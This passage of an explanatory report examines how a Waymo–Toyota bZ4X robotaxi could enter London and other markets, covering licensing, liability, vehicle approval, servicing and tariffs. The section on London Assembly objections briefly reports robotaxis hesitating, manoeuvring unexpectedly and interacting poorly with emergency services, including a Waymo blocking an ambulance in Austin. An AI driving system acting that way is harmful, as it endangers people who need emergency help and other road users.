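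London has the advantage of a single licensing authority. A taxi-like service needs consent from every licensing authority where it operates, and Greater Manchester has ten councils that license taxis. Waymo might find it easier to cover all of London than to operate across a few council areas in a smaller city.

#### Objections from the London Assembly

The London Assembly's Transport Committee, whose elected members scrutinise the mayor's transport policy, published its findings in October in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee can't refuse a permit, but Transport for London may take up its concerns.

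The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complicated roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, had questioned the companies' claims. The committee also heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and about poor interactions with emergency services. Some of these problems are documented in the United States, where a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin. It is also reasonable to doubt that the American safety results would apply in London, but there can be no driverless results from London until a driverless service is allowed there.

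Toyota would find the committee's objection about wheelchairs harder to answer. None of the vehicles on trial in London can carry a passenger who stays in a wheelchair, while all of the city's black cabs can. Toyota has announced no ramp for the bZ4X, so Waymo might have to send a different vehicle to passengers who need a ramp.

#### The full Act

The rest of the 2024 Act is due to take effect in late 2027. It will require a company to take responsibility for how each authorised car drives itself, and a licensed operator to oversee journeys with nobody in charge on board. The passenger permit will continue under the full Act, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025).

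Waymo's Jaguars would go through the pilot scheme if they start before the full Act takes effect. The Toyotas will probably come under the full Act, since they are due in Britain only after 2027. The later start could help them if officials have already gained some experience with Waymo from the Jaguars. But new regulations may take time to settle, and the committee wants the government to hand licensing of these services to TfL, which would change the process again.

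### Who is liable in Britain

In an Uber with Wayve's system, the driver is legally responsible. If a driverless car causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which might be Waymo, Toyota or a company that repaired the car badly.

A cyclist hit by a driverless bZ4X in London would not have to prove which part failed, just as in Tokyo. In Tokyo, the taxi company can escape liability if it proves, among other things, that it took proper care. The British insurer has no such defence, but it can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame.

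The company with the passenger permit remains responsible for the service even when a contractor does the work. If Waymo held the permit and Moove failed to repair a broken door, Waymo would have to answer to the DVSA. The regulator can act against the permit, but the section of the Act on civil penalties for breaking permit rules did not take effect with the rest in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

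### What Waymo and Toyota would have to redo

#### Approval and validation

A special order lists individual cars by their chassis or registration numbers, so an order for the Jaguars would not cover bZ4Xs. Waymo would also have to tell the DVSA about the new model, and might need to change its passenger permit. Toyota already sells the ordinary right-hand-drive bZ4X in Britain, which should make vehicle approval easier. Examiners would still have to look at the backup brakes and steering, along with everything else Toyota adds.

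The car would need at least one change for the United Kingdom, a different socket for rapid charging. Japanese bZ4Xs have a CHAdeMO socket, while British ones have CCS, the European standard. Toyota makes both versions, but it has to fit the right socket at Takaoka alongside Waymo's equipment.

Waymo can't use its Tokyo maps in London, but its Jaguars have been collecting data there since 2025. The Toyotas can use the maps made from that data if Waymo keeps the maps up to date. Much of what Waymo learns about the Toyota in Japan should also apply in London, including how it brakes and turns and how well its sensors stay aligned.

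London also has large roundabouts, speed limits in miles per hour, and bus lanes that other drivers may use only at certain times. Pedestrians can legally cross most roads wherever they like. The software will have learned about these conditions from driving the Jaguars before the first Toyota arrives. By then Waymo will have experience with both the car and the city, though not with that car in that city, so validation should be easier than in Japan. Waymo would still need a new readiness review, partly because the bZ4X will probably have newer sensors than the Jaguars.

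#### Service and parts

Toyota's British dealers can repair an ordinary bZ4X, but they have no reason to know how to calibrate a lidar. Waymo or Moove would need trained technicians and a calibration area in London. They would also need a local stock of special parts, since a replacement bumper with sensor mounts might take six weeks to arrive from Japan by sea.

If each car in a fleet of 100 needed one new bumper a year, the depot would use about two a week. It would need a dozen in stock to cover the wait for the next shipment. Keeping that many is manageable for one part, but a robotaxi has many other parts that an ordinary dealer doesn't stock.

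### Left-hand drive and the other markets

The companies' plans beyond Japan and Britain are much less certain. Waymo currently carries passengers only in the United States. In August 2026 it announced plans to launch in Munich by the end of 2027, which would be its first service in the European Union. It planned to begin by mapping the city and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

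Americans and Germans drive on the right, so Toyota would almost certainly have to make a left-hand-drive taxi for either country. The companies did not mention one in Toyota's announcement, and neither did Dolgov or Nakajima in their statements there.

| Market | Steering side | Status of the bZ4X plan |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Right | Named, from 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Right | Named, after 2027 |
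| United States | Left | Not named, but a current Waymo market |
| Germany | Left | Not named; Waymo plans to serve Munich |
| Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Singapore | Right | Conjecture, based only on the steering side |

The side the steering wheel is on matters to the safety drivers who test the car. The headlights also have to change, because dipped beams for left-hand traffic would dazzle oncoming drivers in Germany.

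The left-hand-drive version should not be especially difficult to make. Toyota already sells ordinary left-hand-drive bZ4Xs in Europe and North America, and the robotaxi it builds with Pony.ai in China is also left-hand drive. Toyota would have to move the steering parts and their backups and repeat many of the tests. The software work would be easier than in Japan because Waymo's software has far more experience of driving on the right than on the left.

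Toyota would not need a new version of the car for a right-hand-drive country such as Australia, but Waymo would have to map cities, get permits and open depots there. Waymo already has maps, permits and depots in the United States, so a left-hand-drive bZ4X would give it more places to use the car than another right-hand-drive country would. That version is unlikely to be ready for the start of service in Munich, however, because Toyota has not announced it and Waymo wants to launch there by the end of 2027.

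### Tariffs

Import duty should not be a problem in Britain, whose trade agreement with Japan removed the duty on Japanese cars in stages, ending in 2026. To qualify, a car must meet rules on where its parts come from, and American driving hardware would make those rules harder to meet. The EU's agreement with Japan also removed its duty on cars, so a bZ4X for Munich would be in a similar position.

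In September 2025 the United States cut its duty on Japanese cars from 27.5% to 15%. At that rate, the duty on a base bZ4X worth ¥5.5 million (about $37,000) would be about $5,500. The 15% rate is far below the 127.5% that Carscoops reported for the Ojai, but Waymo pays no import duty on the finished IONIQ 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia. The rate could change before Toyota has a taxi to export.

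Fitting the driving hardware at Takaoka would increase the import duty, because customs normally charges duty on the value of the whole car. If the hardware is worth $20,000, it would add $3,000 in duty, unless Waymo could claim relief for parts made in the United States. By the earlier estimate, factory integration saves $3,000 to $6,000 in labour and parts on a car bound for the United States, and little on shipping. That duty would cancel at least half of the saving.

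The total duty would then be about $8,500 per car, or 26 cents a trip over five years at the trip rate assumed for Tokyo. Waymo could afford that if it needed the cars. It could also reduce the duty by importing ordinary left-hand-drive bZ4Xs and fitting the hardware in Arizona, but Toyota would then supply only the base vehicle, as Zeekr does now.
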